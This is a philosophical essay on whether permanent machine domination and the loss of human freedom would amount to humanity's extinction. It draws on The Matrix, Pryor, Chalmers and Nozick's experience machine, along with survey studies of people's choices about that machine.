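# Could Humanity End Without Dying? Machine Domination, Lost Free Will and the Idea of Extinction

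## The argument and the terms it uses

Human extinction normally means biological extinction, the death of the last member of *Homo sapiens*. A different worry is that the species survives, and people go on having children and falling in love, but machines run their world and nobody can get free of them. The best-known picture of such a future is the 1999 film *The Matrix*, where machines keep living humans captive inside a shared simulation that the humans take for the real world. Such futures can be called "Matrix scenarios". One can argue that humanity would have ended in a Matrix scenario, and not just figuratively.

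Nobody has written the canonical version of this argument. Its parts lie in several literatures that do not always talk to each other: moral philosophers on simulated lives, free will and manipulation, political theorists on domination, and writers on existential risk on what the word "humanity" covers. Assembled, the parts come to this:

1. Freedom is part of what makes humanity what it is.
2. Under the domination of machines, human beings would lose their freedom for good.
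3. A thing that permanently loses what makes it what it is has ceased to exist.
4. Therefore humanity would be extinct, though human beings went on living.

Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, comes close to the first two premises when he calls the loss of human autonomy an existential risk, but he does not call the result extinction. The nearest support for the third premise is in *‘Humanity’*, where the philosopher Finneron-Burns describes cases in which humans live on and humanity ends. Humans in these cases lose reason, culture or flourishing, but she does not list freedom among the losses.

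A woman in a prison cell is as much a member of *Homo sapiens* as her jailer, so "humanity" in these premises has to mean whatever it is about human beings, beyond species membership, that makes their survival matter. The idea that this includes freedom is an old one. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Plato and Aristotle took the reasoning part of the soul to be its most human part. In the *Republic*, Plato pictures that part as a human being who shares the soul with a lion and a many-headed beast, and he calls the soul just when the human being rules the other two. The 2014 edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on free will links it to the dignity of persons, the credit they deserve for their achievements, and the value of love and friendship. These views suggest that freedom is valuable, but they do not yet show that it is part of what humanity *is*.

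### Extinct, or as bad as extinct

The conclusion can be read literally, to mean that a Matrix scenario is an extinction because something that existed no longer does. It can also be read as an evaluative claim that the scenario is as bad as an extinction, whatever we call it.

On the literal reading, humanity without freedom would no longer exist, just as a bronze statue no longer exists once a foundry has melted it down, even though all the bronze remains. A defender of the evaluative reading can allow that humanity would still exist but would have lost nearly everything that made it valuable, like a kitchen knife that has rusted until it no longer cuts.

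Finneron-Burns finds the same ambiguity in the work of another philosopher, Johann Frick, who holds that we have reason to see humanity survive "in a flourishing state". She cannot tell whether Frick thinks humanity would end if it stopped flourishing, or would continue without what gave it value. The two readings here differ on the same question, with freedom in place of flourishing.

Each reading needs its own support. To defend the literal reading, a philosopher has to say what humanity consists in and show that freedom is essential to it. The third premise doesn't independently support that claim. If "what makes it what it is" means an essential property, the premise is close to a truism, and the argument depends entirely on showing that freedom is essential. If the phrase means only what is typical of a thing, or best in it, the premise is false, as the rusted knife shows. The argument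 seems strongest to a reader who equivocates, taking the phrase in the weaker sense in the first premise and the stronger sense in the third.

The words "for good" also cause trouble for the literal reading. If freedom were essential to humanity, losing it for a single afternoon would end humanity. Permanence would add nothing, except perhaps to rule out cases where something stops existing and later starts again, as a watch might when it is taken apart and reassembled. There is also a moral problem, because if each person needed freedom to be human, enslaved people would have been less than human, which is roughly what many of their owners claimed. Anyone who defends the literal reading should therefore attribute the freedom to humanity as a whole, and say that humanity survives the enslavement of some of its members but not of all of them forever.

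Someone who defends the evaluative reading can drop the third premise. She must instead explain why extinction would be bad and give a reason to think that the permanent loss of freedom would be bad in the same way and to the same degree. The words "for good" matter because ten years of captivity followed by an escape would be terrible but would leave the rest of the human future intact. People may well judge the comparison differently, depending on why they think extinction is bad. Those who mind it because it prevents happy lives will think a world of contented captives much less bad, while those who mind it because it cuts short science, art and the growth of justice will want to know how much of these the captives could still pursue.

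Neither reading implies the other. A person might agree that humanity had literally ended but find the outcome tolerable because the beings who came after led pleasant lives. Or she might insist that humanity still existed, but was so miserable that extinction would have been better.

### Four kinds of freedom

So far "freedom" has had several meanings, but the first two premises support the conclusion only if it means the same thing in both. Philosophers distinguish at least four kinds of freedom that matter here.

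The standard definition of *free will*, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, is the control over one's actions that one needs in order to be responsible for them. A man who stays in on Saturday because he would rather read has this control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) gives the example of Luke, an agoraphobic whose dread of open spaces is so strong that he cannot even choose to go outside. Luke lacks this control, so nobody would blame him for missing a birthday party in the park.

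Luke's case also shows why philosophers disagree about what free will requires. Hobbes, Hume and others in their tradition held, roughly, that a person could have done otherwise if she would have done otherwise had she chosen to. Luke passes that test, because his door is unlocked and he would go out if he chose to. His difficulty is in choosing to. A stricter test is whether he could have chosen to leave the house with everything up to the moment of decision, including his illness, held fixed. Luke fails this test, which seems right. But if determinism is true, so that the past and the laws of nature together allow only one future, then everybody always fails it.

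Compatibilism is the view that people can have free will even if determinism is true, while incompatibilism is the view that determinism would rule out free will. Free will scepticism is the view that nobody has free will.

For a sceptic about free will, the argument about machines fails if "freedom" means free will, because machines cannot take away what nobody had. If free will were also essential to humanity, humanity would never have existed. A sceptic might still rebuild the argument on another kind of freedom. Spinoza denied free will but thought that people could be self-determined, to a greater or lesser degree, when true ideas about reality governed their emotions. A captive in a simulation would presumably have few true ideas. The feeling of choosing freely does not settle whether the captive is free. Strawson (2011) observes in *Free will* that in many people the experience of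 choice produces a conviction of responsibility that no philosophical argument weakens, and a captive could have that conviction as strongly as anyone else.

*Autonomy* means governing one's life by one's own motives and values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), freedom in the ordinary sense concerns whether a person can act, while autonomy concerns whether the desires that move her are independent and authentic. *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003), from the same encyclopedia, gives the example of a driver whom nobody is stopping from going where she likes. She is addicted to cigarettes and takes a detour to reach the tobacconist before it closes, although she will probably miss a train to an appointment she cares about and wishes she did not have the craving.

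In that story she cannot control the craving. If she could have resisted it and knew that she could, we could fairly blame her for the missed appointment, so she would have kept her free will, but she would still have acted on a motive she disowns. Conversely, if Luke loves his house and his books and would stay in on Saturday even if he were well, he stays for reasons that are entirely his own. But he cannot choose to leave, so he lacks free will in this matter if free will requires that ability.

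Philosophers disagree about what makes a motive one's own. Harry Frankfurt's influential answer is that a person must want to be moved by the desire that moves her, which the driver does not. Critics reply that someone who tampered with her desires may also have tampered with her approval of them, and some add a condition about how she came to have the desires and the approval.

*Domination* is being subject to another's unchecked power to interfere, whether or not the other ever uses it. The idea comes from the republican tradition in political theory, and its leading modern proponent is Philip Pettit. Consider a wife whose kind and generous husband never interferes with her choices, though their society's norms would let him block them whenever he pleased. On Pettit's account he still dominates her, because she depends on his good will, and employers and neighbours will treat her as dependent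 on him. She may still have free will and autonomy, in that she is responsible for what she does and her values are her own.

Some critics doubt that domination differs from a high risk of interference. Others object that domination may be everywhere, since for any person there is some group that could stop her if its members joined forces. If so, nobody has ever been free of domination, and machines could not take that freedom from us, just as they could not take away free will if sceptics are right that nobody has it. Republicans answer that a group dominates someone only if its members are organised to act together, or ready to be.

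It is unclear whether a machine can dominate people, because theorists disagree about whether only an agent can dominate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) explains the standard republican view that "to be dominated is to have a master", and that a master has to be an agent, something that acts on beliefs and desires. The entry also discusses warehouse and delivery workers supervised by an algorithm that sets their workloads and can cut their hours or dismiss them, usually with no way for them to contest it. A strict republican would say that the workers' master is the firm using the algorithm. Other theorists think that systems and norms can dominate without any particular person doing so. A machine ruler with aims of its own would probably count as dominating people on both views, while software that merely runs everything might count only on the second.

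*Collective self-rule* is the ability of human beings to decide their future together. A town has a little of it when its residents vote on whether to build a bypass. Unlike the other kinds, it belongs to a group, so a group can have it while its members have very little freedom of their own. Benjamin Constant wrote in 1819 that the citizens of the ancient republics debated war and peace and voted on the laws together, and saw no inconsistency between that liberty and the complete subjection of each individual to the group. A permanent minority in a modern democracy can be in a similar position, since it takes part in every vote but always loses.

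People can also lose collective self-rule and keep the rest. A fishing village, for example, may depend on a world price that nobody sets. When the price falls, the young people leave, and nothing the village decides makes any difference. Each fisherman is still responsible for what he does and lives by his own values. If only agents can dominate, the fishermen also have no master, at least where the price is concerned.

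### Four questions for any case

Since these freedoms come apart, it will not do to ask of a Matrix scenario, or of any milder case, whether the people in it are "free". Four narrower questions are more useful:

1. Are people cut off from the truth about their situation?
2. Does someone or something else control their will?
3. Do they have a master?
4. Have they lost a common say over the future?

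The question about truth does not correspond to any of the four freedoms. It is on the list because people easily mistake deception for a loss of freedom. A patient whose doctor hides a fatal diagnosis might spend the spring planning a holiday for the following year. The doctor has wronged her and her plans will fail, but she still makes them herself, for her own reasons. It is less obvious whether people would still do so if the deception covered a whole world.

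The question about control covers both free will and autonomy, because a controller who interferes with someone's mind usually threatens both. The word "control" needs some care, since a machine could keep people indoors either by locking the doors, which restricts what they can do but leaves their wills alone, or by making them want to stay.

Whether people have a master is a separate question from whether they are controlled, since the kind husband is his wife's master even though he controls nothing that she wants or decides. Life under a master can also be pleasant or unpleasant.

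One person can acquire a master or lose control of her will while others don't, but no one can lose a *common* say over the future alone. This makes the fourth question the natural place to test whether a loss is "for good". Even if machines took every kind of freedom from everyone now living, their children might get free. The loss would be permanent only if no later generation could undo it.

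## The world of the film The Matrix

*The Matrix* begins in an unnamed city in 1999. Thomas Anderson, a programmer who calls himself Neo when he hacks, learns from a rebel named Morpheus that the year is really around 2199 and that the city is a computer simulation. Humans built intelligent machines, fought a war against them and lost. During the war, humans blackened the sky to cut off the machines' solar power, and the machines turned to growing people for the energy their bodies give off. Each captive lies in a pod, wired to the simulation from birth. The captives share one simulation, so two friends having lunch there are really talking to each other, though their bodies lie in separate pods.

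Programs called agents police this world. An agent can take over an inhabitant's simulated body, and anyone who dies in the simulation also dies in the pod. A small number of free humans live in an underground city called Zion, where food and comforts are scarce. Some of them hack back into the Matrix to free others. One of these rebels, Cypher, betrays the rest because he wants to return to the simulation for good.

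*Smith Interrogates Morpheus Transcript* records the agent Smith explaining that the machines built an earlier Matrix before Neo's, a perfect world in which nobody suffered. It was a disaster, and "entire crops were lost", meaning crops of people. Some blamed the programming language, which they thought could not describe a perfect human world. Smith thinks humans define reality through misery, so they kept trying to wake up. The machines then modelled the Matrix on the late twentieth century, which Smith calls the peak of "your civilization". He says it really became the machines' civilization once they started thinking for humans, and he compares humanity to the dinosaurs.

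Smith talks about a species with billions of living members as if it had died out, which comes very close to claiming that humanity can end without dying. But he is a jailer taunting a prisoner, and he does not argue for the claim.

The sequel *The Matrix Reloaded* (2003) complicates the history when Neo meets the Architect, the program that designed the Matrix. According to The Matrix 101, a guide to the films, the Architect's second version included war and violence and failed too. Another program discovered that this was because people had no choice. Once the machines offered them one, even one they felt only unconsciously, more than 99 per cent accepted the simulation. The others refused it and end up in Zion.

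The machines tolerate Zion because it collects the people who would otherwise disrupt the Matrix, but they periodically destroy it. In dialogue IMDb quotes, the Architect says the coming destruction will be the sixth. Zion's rebels believe in a prophecy about a liberator called the One, but the prophecy is part of the machines' plan. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Matrix Reloaded, The*, the One's job is to reboot the Matrix. He then picks twenty-three people to found Zion again. If Neo, the current One, refuses, everyone in the Matrix will die as well. Neo points out that the machines need humans for power. Fandom's *Architect* quotes the reply: "There are levels of survival we are prepared to accept." Neo refuses anyway. By the end of the next film, *The Matrix Revolutions*, he has won a truce, and the Architect agrees to free the inhabitants who want to leave.

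### Four answers

The inhabitants seem cut off from the truth about their situation. Neo thinks that he has hair and that the sun is shining, while his bald body lies in a pod under a black sky.

On the whole, the machines do not control anyone's will. They decide what reaches an inhabitant's senses and leave her to make up her own mind. If they send rain, she will probably take an umbrella, just as people do in ordinary rain. There are exceptions. When the agents interrogate Neo, they seal his mouth shut and put a tracking device in his body, and he later wakes at home believing it was a nightmare. When an agent takes over somebody's body, that person does nothing while the agent acts.

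Agent Smith has beliefs and plans, and he hates the smell of humans, so he and his fellow agents count as the inhabitants' masters even on a strict republican view of domination.

Humans have also lost nearly all collective control over the future. People inside the Matrix can vote and pass laws, but only about the simulation and only as far as the machines allow. Zion's people govern themselves and organise their own defence, but the machines decide whether the city survives.

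### Pryor on what is bad about it

Viewers who think the inhabitants of the Matrix are badly off could say this is because they are deceived, have a master or have lost their future. In *What's So Bad About Living in the Matrix*, the philosopher James Pryor rules out the alternatives and concludes that the worst thing is their slavery.

Pryor begins with people who think nothing is wrong, because a world that seems real to you is real "for you". Suppose Jeremy thinks he works on the fortieth floor of an office building, and believes in his world so firmly that he would go insane and die if Morpheus tried to wake him. Verificationists hold that there are no facts beyond what somebody could in principle find out. On a personal version of their view, it is a fact for Jeremy that he works there. Pryor replies that the machines could then make it true, for the people in the pods, that the war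 between humans and machines never happened, just by removing all the evidence. He thinks this sounds like a lie, though he admits his objections to verificationism are not conclusive.

Even if their experiences are good, the inhabitants may have reason to mind being mistaken about their surroundings. Pryor tests whether good experiences are all that people value by asking his students to imagine an offer of ten dollars, on the condition that their friends will ridicule them in secret. He would hypnotise them to make them forget the bargain, and they would never find out about the ridicule. At least 95 per cent turn the money down. An imaginary offer in a classroom is weak evidence about what people value most, but Pryor only needs it to show that they value something besides their own experiences.

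It is harder to identify something that the inhabitants value but lack. Pryor looks for something that people inside and outside the Matrix would both want, and would mean the same thing when they talk about it. Steak is a poor example because someone who has spent his whole life in the Matrix may use "eating steak" to mean what he does there, in which case he has eaten steak.

One possible drawback of living in the Matrix is the loss of scientific knowledge. Physicists there are probably wrong about the basic laws of nature, but most non-physicists wouldn't be very upset to learn that. Another is the loss of real friendship. Pryor imagines that you are about to lose your memory and move to a distant colony, and can choose in advance whether your friends there will be real people or lifelike shells run by a program with no inner life. Most people he knows would choose real people, even if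 affording them meant living with more cockroaches. But this doesn't count against the Matrix in the film, where most of your friends are real people in other pods.

The remaining problem is freedom. The inhabitants "may be contented slaves, unaware of their chains", Pryor writes, but they are still slaves. He objects more to how little control people have over their future than to the energy farming, since the machines may be taking only energy that nobody was using. The machines keep the simulation near the end of the twentieth century, so presumably they have to wipe everyone's memory and start again whenever it runs on too long. People can still open a restaurant, but anyone who spends forty years on a lasting social reform will lose all of it at the next reset. And if computer scientists in the simulation came close to building an artificial intelligence, the machines would probably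 sabotage them.

Pryor makes clear that the resets and the sabotage are guesses. The Daily Princetonian (2003) reported in February of that year that his essay would appear on the film's official website, so he wrote it before *The Matrix Reloaded* came out. The reboots in the sequel fit his guess about resets fairly well, though it does not make clear what the inhabitants forget.

### Benign and hostile versions

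Pryor also asks whether it matters who runs the Matrix and why. In one hypothetical case, the machines never fought us and built the Matrix out of kindness, because the real world was harsh. In another, humans won the war, took over the equipment and plugged themselves in because life was more fun inside it.

In the version that humans run, nobody is a slave, at least in the generation that chose it. Pryor concedes at the end of his essay that the Matrix might not be so bad if it involved no enslavement and the other people in it were real. In the version with kind machines, life might be pleasant, but the machines would still decide what became of us. Pryor says that we don't want other intelligent agents to do that, *especially* when they care most about their energy farms. The "especially" implies that hostile motives make things worse, but that good ones would not remove the complaint.

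However, he complains both that somebody else is in charge and that no long-term effort can succeed, and either could be true without the other. If humans ran the Matrix themselves and voted to relive the 1990s forever, wiping their memories every ten years, they would have no master, but no reform or discovery would last. If hostile machines ran it instead, but never reset it and didn't interfere because that was too much work, their captives could found a university that lasted a thousand years, although the machines could shut it down at any time.

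Pryor's word "slavery" fits the second world better, but his examples of what is bad about slavery fit the first. The first world also looks more like an extinction, because human history has stopped there. This complicates an argument about machine domination, since no machine dominates anyone in that world.

### Chalmers on whether the world is an illusion

Pryor describes a standard view that inhabitants like Jeremy have many false beliefs about their surroundings, though he suspects that some of their words may mean something different from ours. David Chalmers (2003) goes much further in *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, arguing that people who have always lived in a simulation are mostly right about the world around them.

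Philosophers usually treat the idea that I have always been in a simulation as a sceptical hypothesis, something I cannot rule out and which would make most of my beliefs false if it were true. Chalmers thinks that it is a hypothesis about what the world is made of and where it came from. He breaks it into three claims:

1. Physical processes consist of computations at a level beneath the particles that physics describes.
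2. Beings outside physical space and time created the physical world.
3. My mind is outside physical space and time too, but it receives perceptions from the physical world and acts on it.

He argues that we cannot rule out any of them, and that none would overturn our everyday beliefs. If physicists found bits underneath electrons, they would have discovered what electrons are made of, and there would still be electrons. Many people believe that God created the world and also believe in tables. Descartes thought his mind was not physical, but he still thought he had a body.

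Chalmers then combines the three claims and adds that the creators designed the computation to simulate a world. The result describes someone who has always been in a matrix, his word for any such simulation. He concludes that anyone who accepts the combined claims should accept that they have always been in a matrix, and vice versa. Since the three claims do not make tables unreal, living in a matrix does not make them unreal either. A woman in the Matrix who believes that she is sitting at a table is right, even if she does not know what tables are ultimately made of.

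Chalmers argues that any computation detailed enough to simulate the whole physical world could underlie a real one, regardless of how it runs or why somebody built it. The obvious objection is that a simulation of a thing is not the thing, since a storm simulated at a weather office gets nobody wet. Chalmers answers that the computation must also produce people's experiences of the objects in the right way. The simulated storm does not meet this condition because nobody is connected to it, so it is only a simulation.

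One could object that real tables must be arranged in real space, and that nothing inside a computer is arranged like a dining room. Chalmers answers that physicists already take seriously the idea that space emerges from something non-spatial, and that they would not conclude from such a discovery that space doesn't exist. His argument seems to me to depend most on this point. A reader who thinks we know directly what space is, and not just as whatever causes our experiences of it, has a reason to disagree.

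Chalmers also argues that Neo is right to think he has hair, even though his body in the pod is bald. Neo's word "hair" refers to what he has always called hair, which exists in the computer. He can likewise be right that he is out in the sun while his brain is in the dark. If Descartes was right that the mind is separate from the body, no sunlight falls on our minds even when we are standing in the sun.

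Some words do not shift in this way. Chalmers thinks that "friend" and "action" mean the same inside a simulation as outside it, and that the inhabitants really have friends and perform actions. "Free" and "slave" look like such words too, and Pryor relies on something similar when he says that people inside and outside mean the same thing by political freedom. If so, an inhabitant is right in saying "I have hair" but wrong in saying "I am nobody's slave."

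The philosopher Benoit Gaultier (2023) suggests that if Chalmers's reasons show that the inhabitants' everyday beliefs are true, the same reasons show that the inhabitants' beliefs about the fundamental nature of reality are true, though Chalmers thinks those could be mistaken. Gaultier adds that the inhabitants might have true beliefs about the fundamental nature of reality and still be ignorant of it. On his view, the number of false beliefs a captive holds would be a poor measure of what she is missing.

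Chalmers's conclusion also needs qualifications before it fits the film. It covers only people who have always been in the simulation. A woman from Zion who was plugged in tonight and thought she was in Las Vegas would be wrong, because her words would still refer to the world she grew up in. If the simulation began recently, its inhabitants have false beliefs about the distant past. And if its makers interfere, people may have much less control over events than they think. Chalmers points out that an interfering god would limit our control in the same way, even without a simulation. That is a good defence of simulations, but the captives would still be under someone else's control.

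In his later book *Reality+* (2022), Chalmers also defends a claim about value, which he sums up in *The Simulation Hypothesis* as "We can live a good life in a simulation." In *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, a reply to other critics, he says that such a life can be roughly as good as life outside. This is compatible with Pryor's view because the Matrix is also a prison, and being in a prison can make a life bad even if being in a simulation does not. The inhabitants are wrong about who runs the world, though they may be right about the weather and the furniture.

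### The power to begin something new

In an essay on the film for the same collection as Chalmers's, Hubert Dreyfus and Stephen Dreyfus agree that most of the inhabitants' beliefs are true. They make an exception for beliefs about causes, such as the belief that germs cause disease. Chalmers disagrees, because virtual germs in the computer really cause virtual disease.

The Dreyfuses' main complaint is that people in the Matrix can pursue the goals their world already offers but cannot open up new worlds, meaning new ways of living in which different things matter to people. They take from Martin Heidegger the idea that this power is what makes human beings special. The first monks used it when they gave up families and property and organised the whole day around prayer.

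If the Dreyfuses are right, the power to begin new ways of living is part of what human beings are, and a world that removed it forever might end humanity on the literal reading. Pryor's essay does not give the argument about extinction this support, because it says only that we value being in charge of our future.

It is less clear that a simulation would remove the power to begin a new way of living. If a simulation of the kind Chalmers describes reproduced the physical world in enough detail, people could found monasteries without anyone programming them in, because they could put up the buildings and write the rules themselves. The machines would have to stop them with agents or resets, and then the machines would be causing the loss, not the simulation. Another difficulty is that most people never begin a new way of living and are no less human for it. The power would have to belong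 to humanity over its history, with most people taking part only by joining what a few others have started.

### Do the captives still choose?

People in the Matrix deliberate, fall in love, break promises and rebel. Neo is still inside it when Morpheus offers him a red pill that will show him the truth and a blue pill that will return him to his old life. Neo takes the red pill. He seems responsible for that choice, and so seems to have free will.

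Suppose Jeremy lies about a colleague to get her promotion. The office is virtual, but the colleague is a person in another pod, and she has lost something she worked for. Jeremy knew what he was doing and nobody made him do it, so it would be strange to excuse him just because the office isn't physical.

Neither compatibilists nor incompatibilists have much reason to think otherwise. Compatibilists care about how Jeremy's choice came about, and it came about in the usual way. Incompatibilists will worry about determinism, but the brain in the pod obeys the same laws of nature as any other brain.

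The inhabitants of the Matrix lack information, and this limits what they are responsible for. If someone has swapped the labels in a hospital, a nurse who injects the wrong drug acts freely but does not murder her patient. In the same way, the inhabitants supply the machines with energy, but nobody could blame them for it. Their ignorance is also a reason to treat the Architect's statistic with some suspicion, since someone who accepts the simulation at a nearly unconscious level, without knowing that it is one, has not consented to captivity. But the statistic does count against the idea that machine rule destroys free will, because by the Architect's account the Matrix failed when the machines tried to run it without giving people a choice.

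The rebels are a harder case. The Take's *The Matrix Reloaded, Explained* quotes Neo's conclusion that the prophecy was "another system of control". The machines expect a small share of people to refuse the simulation, and they have a city ready to receive them. But they can expect that choice without causing it, just as an insurance company can predict roughly how many drivers will crash next year without making any of them crash. The machines go further than the insurer because they also use the prophecy to steer the One towards the reboot, although this fails with Neo. Their steering raises the question of how much manipulation a choice can withstand and still be free, but secret control of people's desires would raise it more sharply than the film does.

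In his notes, Chalmers raises a puzzle about mind and body. The simulated bodies presumably contain simulated brains, so either the simulated brain or the one in the pod could be moving the body. The machines could ignore the outputs of the brain in the pod, and nobody would notice as long as the two brains stayed in matching states. A woman would decide to raise her arm and her arm would go up, but her decision would not have caused the movement. With this small change, the captives would no longer act at all, although their desires, characters and sense of choosing would be just as before.

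### What the second premise needs

The second premise was that humans would permanently lose their freedom under machine domination. How far the film supports this premise depends on the kind of freedom in question.

If freedom means having no master, the first part of the premise is trivially true, because people dominated by machines have a master by definition. The difficult part is the claim that they lose their freedom "for good", which is false in the films. Some people escape and free others, and in the end the machines agree to let people leave. The premise would be true only if the story had no way out and no Zion.

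She could not stop there, because the Architect says that people reject a simulation that gives them no choice. Perhaps the machines learn to breed people who never refuse, or build a second simulation for the rebels, who wake up in it, believe they have escaped and spend their lives fighting a war that isn't real. Even then, the machines might one day break down or relent. The loss would be permanent only if they kept both their power and their purposes for as long as human beings existed.

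Much the same additions would make the loss of collective self-rule permanent. The machines would also have to keep undoing whatever the inhabitants decided together, as Pryor supposes they do. Otherwise the inhabitants would keep a real but limited say over their common life.

For people to lose their free will and autonomy, the story would need a different kind of addition. The machines would have to control more than people's senses, either by cutting the link between decision and action, as in Chalmers's puzzle, or by choosing people's desires and values for them. The pods, the simulation and the agents do not imply either of these.

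This limits how a defender of the argument can use the film. The freedoms its captives have most clearly lost are freedom from a master and a shared say over the future, so she would have to show that one of these is part of what makes humanity what it is. Pryor only gives her a reason to think that people value both.

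## The experience machine: are simulated lives worse?

The Matrix is a prison as well as a simulation, so it is hard to tell from the film how bad a simulated life would be in itself. *The Experience Machine* (Nozick, 1974), a passage in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, describes a simulation without jailers. Neuropsychologists offer to stimulate your brain so that you think and feel you are writing a great novel or making a friend, while you float in a tank. You pick two years of experiences from a large library, then come out for ten minutes or ten hours to pick the next two years. Inside, you think it is all really happening. Everybody else can plug in too, so you don't need to stay out to look after them. Nozick asks whether you would plug in for life.

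Nozick thinks we would refuse to plug into the machine because we want to do certain things, such as swim the Channel, and not just have the experience of doing them. He thinks we also want to be a certain sort of person, and that many of us want to stay open to contact with something deeper than anything people can build. The machine can only imitate that contact.

Nozick then imagines better machines. A transformation machine would make you brave or witty before you got into the tank. A result machine would produce in the world whatever results you would have produced, so a hospital you would have founded would open and treat patients without any effort from you. Nozick finds these machines disturbing because they live our lives for us. He suggests that we want to live our own lives in contact with reality. He believes this has something to do with free will but does not say what.

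In *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick returned to the machine, this time supplied by friendly beings from another galaxy. You can go in for the rest of your life without remembering that you did. He asks whether this would be the best possible life, or tie for best, because all that matters is how a life feels from the inside. Someone can answer no and still think life on the machine would be fairly good, and not nearly as bad as extinction.

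Nozick also points out that parents would not wish their children a happy life built on undetected deceptions, with friends who snicker behind their backs and a spouse who has secret affairs. He adds that a person on the machine would seem to make no choices at all, let alone free ones.

### A kind of suicide

In the 1974 passage Nozick writes that "plugging into the machine is a kind of suicide". He means that someone who has floated in the tank for a long time is no longer any particular sort of person, so there is no fact about whether she is brave or kind.

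This conclusion seems hasty. A sleeping firefighter is brave because of what she would do if the alarm rang, and she would presumably still be brave after one night in the tank. After forty years without making a decision she might not be, just as a pianist may no longer be able to play after forty years away from the piano. Whether she can be brave in the tank also depends on what the machine does. If it gives her the experience of running into a burning house, her courage plays no part in what happens. But if it shows her the house and lets her choose what to do, she can act bravely or cowardly even though the fire is simulated.

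Some philosophers have worried that plugging in might literally be suicide. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* describes Christopher Belshaw's argument that a person with no special gifts would find it odd to rival Proust. To make her believe it, the machine would have to alter her mind so much that she might not be the same person. The article replies that Nozick means us to assume that she survives, so the worry contradicts a premise of the thought experiment. That reply is fair if the purpose is to find out what makes a life go well, but it doesn't settle whether plugging in would be a kind of death, because it assumes that the person survives.

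### What the refusals show

Philosophers have mostly used the machine to argue against hedonism, the view that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences make a life go well or badly for the person who lives it. If hedonism is true, contented captives are no worse off for what they have lost, whether a simulation or childhood conditioning keeps them contented.

The argument against hedonism starts from the fact that most people turn the machine down. The philosopher Dan Weijers surveyed first-year marketing and philosophy students. Of the 79 who read Nozick's own version, 66 (84 per cent) preferred reality (Weijers, 2013, *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*).

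Professional philosophers give similar answers. David Bourget and David Chalmers invited about 7,700 philosophers, mostly in English-speaking countries, to take the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, and about 1,800 did. About 77 per cent said they would not enter the machine or leaned towards that answer, while about 13 per cent said they would or leaned that way. But the question was only whether they would enter, and a philosopher may decline for reasons that have nothing to do with how well her life would go.

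If so many people refuse the greatest pleasure on offer, the best explanation may be that something besides experience makes a life go well. This argument isn't a proof, because hedonists can respond with a better explanation of the refusals, and they have proposed several.

One possible reason people refuse the experience machine is that they are thinking of somebody else. When the philosopher Guido Löhr put versions of the thought experiment to other philosophers, one answered that they could not ignore their husband and son. That is a good reason to stay out of the machine, but it doesn't show that life inside would go badly.

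Another is that people don't accept the story as told. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of the students who refused in Weijers's survey seemed to reject part of it, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. He thought another 10 per cent were being overly imaginative, because they called the machine scary or unnatural. The encyclopedia objects that the machine's artificiality is one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing. Löhr found failures of both kinds in 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality and 39 per cent of the laypeople, so training in philosophy does not seem to prevent them.

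A third explanation is status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, describes studies in which students received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random and could then swap at no cost. Only about 10 per cent did, although roughly half must have received the one they liked less. Entering the machine is a much bigger change than swapping a mug, because it means giving up the only life one knows.

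### Reversing the choice

In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested for this bias by telling students they were already in a machine. The blog post *a response to experience machine* (2022) quotes his wording: "You were not supposed to be connected; someone else was." The students could go back to their real lives or stay connected, in which case the company would remove their memory of the conversation.

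De Brigard gave each version to about two dozen students. In one, real life meant a maximum-security prison, and 87 per cent chose to stay in the machine. In another, it meant being a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, and only half chose to stay. In a third, the students learned only that their real life was nothing like the life they had known, and 59 per cent chose to stay.

People can value contact with reality without thinking it is worth a lifetime in a cell. The 13 per cent who chose reality in the prison version are therefore a poor measure of how many people prefer it once the choice is reversed, though summaries sometimes use the figure that way. The Monaco version is better evidence of bias, because half the students turned down a life that was both real and luxurious. But there were so few students that a handful of different answers would have changed the result a lot.

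It also isn't clear that staying in the machine is irrational. Anyone who leaves loses the people she knows, or at least her experience of them, and Basil Smith argued in 2011 that this loss could account for much of De Brigard's findings. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, followed this up with Americans recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. He asked 140 of them to imagine being offered a place in a private machine where they would meet no real people, and 42 per cent thought accepting would be best for them. He asked another 101 to imagine that their friends and family had already gone into machines of their own, and the share rose to 68 per cent.

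If the second group stayed out of the machine, they would keep the real world, including their houses and towns, but lose the company of their friends and family. Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, concludes that people matter more to us than reality does. The comparison supports a narrower claim, that reality is much less attractive when the people you love have left it. A woman who no longer wants to go to the village pub after her friends have moved away may still have valued the fact that they were real.

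### What status quo bias leaves unexplained

Weijers prefers a case about a stranger called Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all his best experiences came in the machine. He must now choose one permanently, and participants say which would be best for him, ignoring his family and society. Of 77 students, 55 per cent chose the machine, compared with 16 per cent in Nozick's version.

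Weijers changed Nozick's scenario in three steps. By his figures, removing what he considered distractions accounts for about 16 points of the difference. Asking about a stranger instead of oneself adds about 12, and dividing the stranger's past between machine and reality adds another 12. Only that last step is aimed directly at status quo bias, and it accounts for less than a third of the change, although choosing for a stranger may also weaken the bias. Even after all three steps, nearly half the students sent the stranger, Boris, back to a much less enjoyable reality.

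Two versions of Weijers's scenario differ on whether people in the machine really make their own choices. In 2011 he told students that people in the machine "still made autonomous decisions", and about 60 per cent of 124 thought Boris should go in. In the later version, people only felt as if they made such decisions, and the share was 55 per cent. One would expect a drop if people cared about really choosing, but the two versions went to different groups of students, and a gap this small could easily be chance.

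Boris's life in the machine is far more enjoyable than his life outside, so the case doesn't show how people would choose if both lives were equally happy. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, rewrote the case so that they were. Of 81 people on Mechanical Turk, 73 said Boris should choose the real life. Seven of the other eight gave explanations suggesting that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

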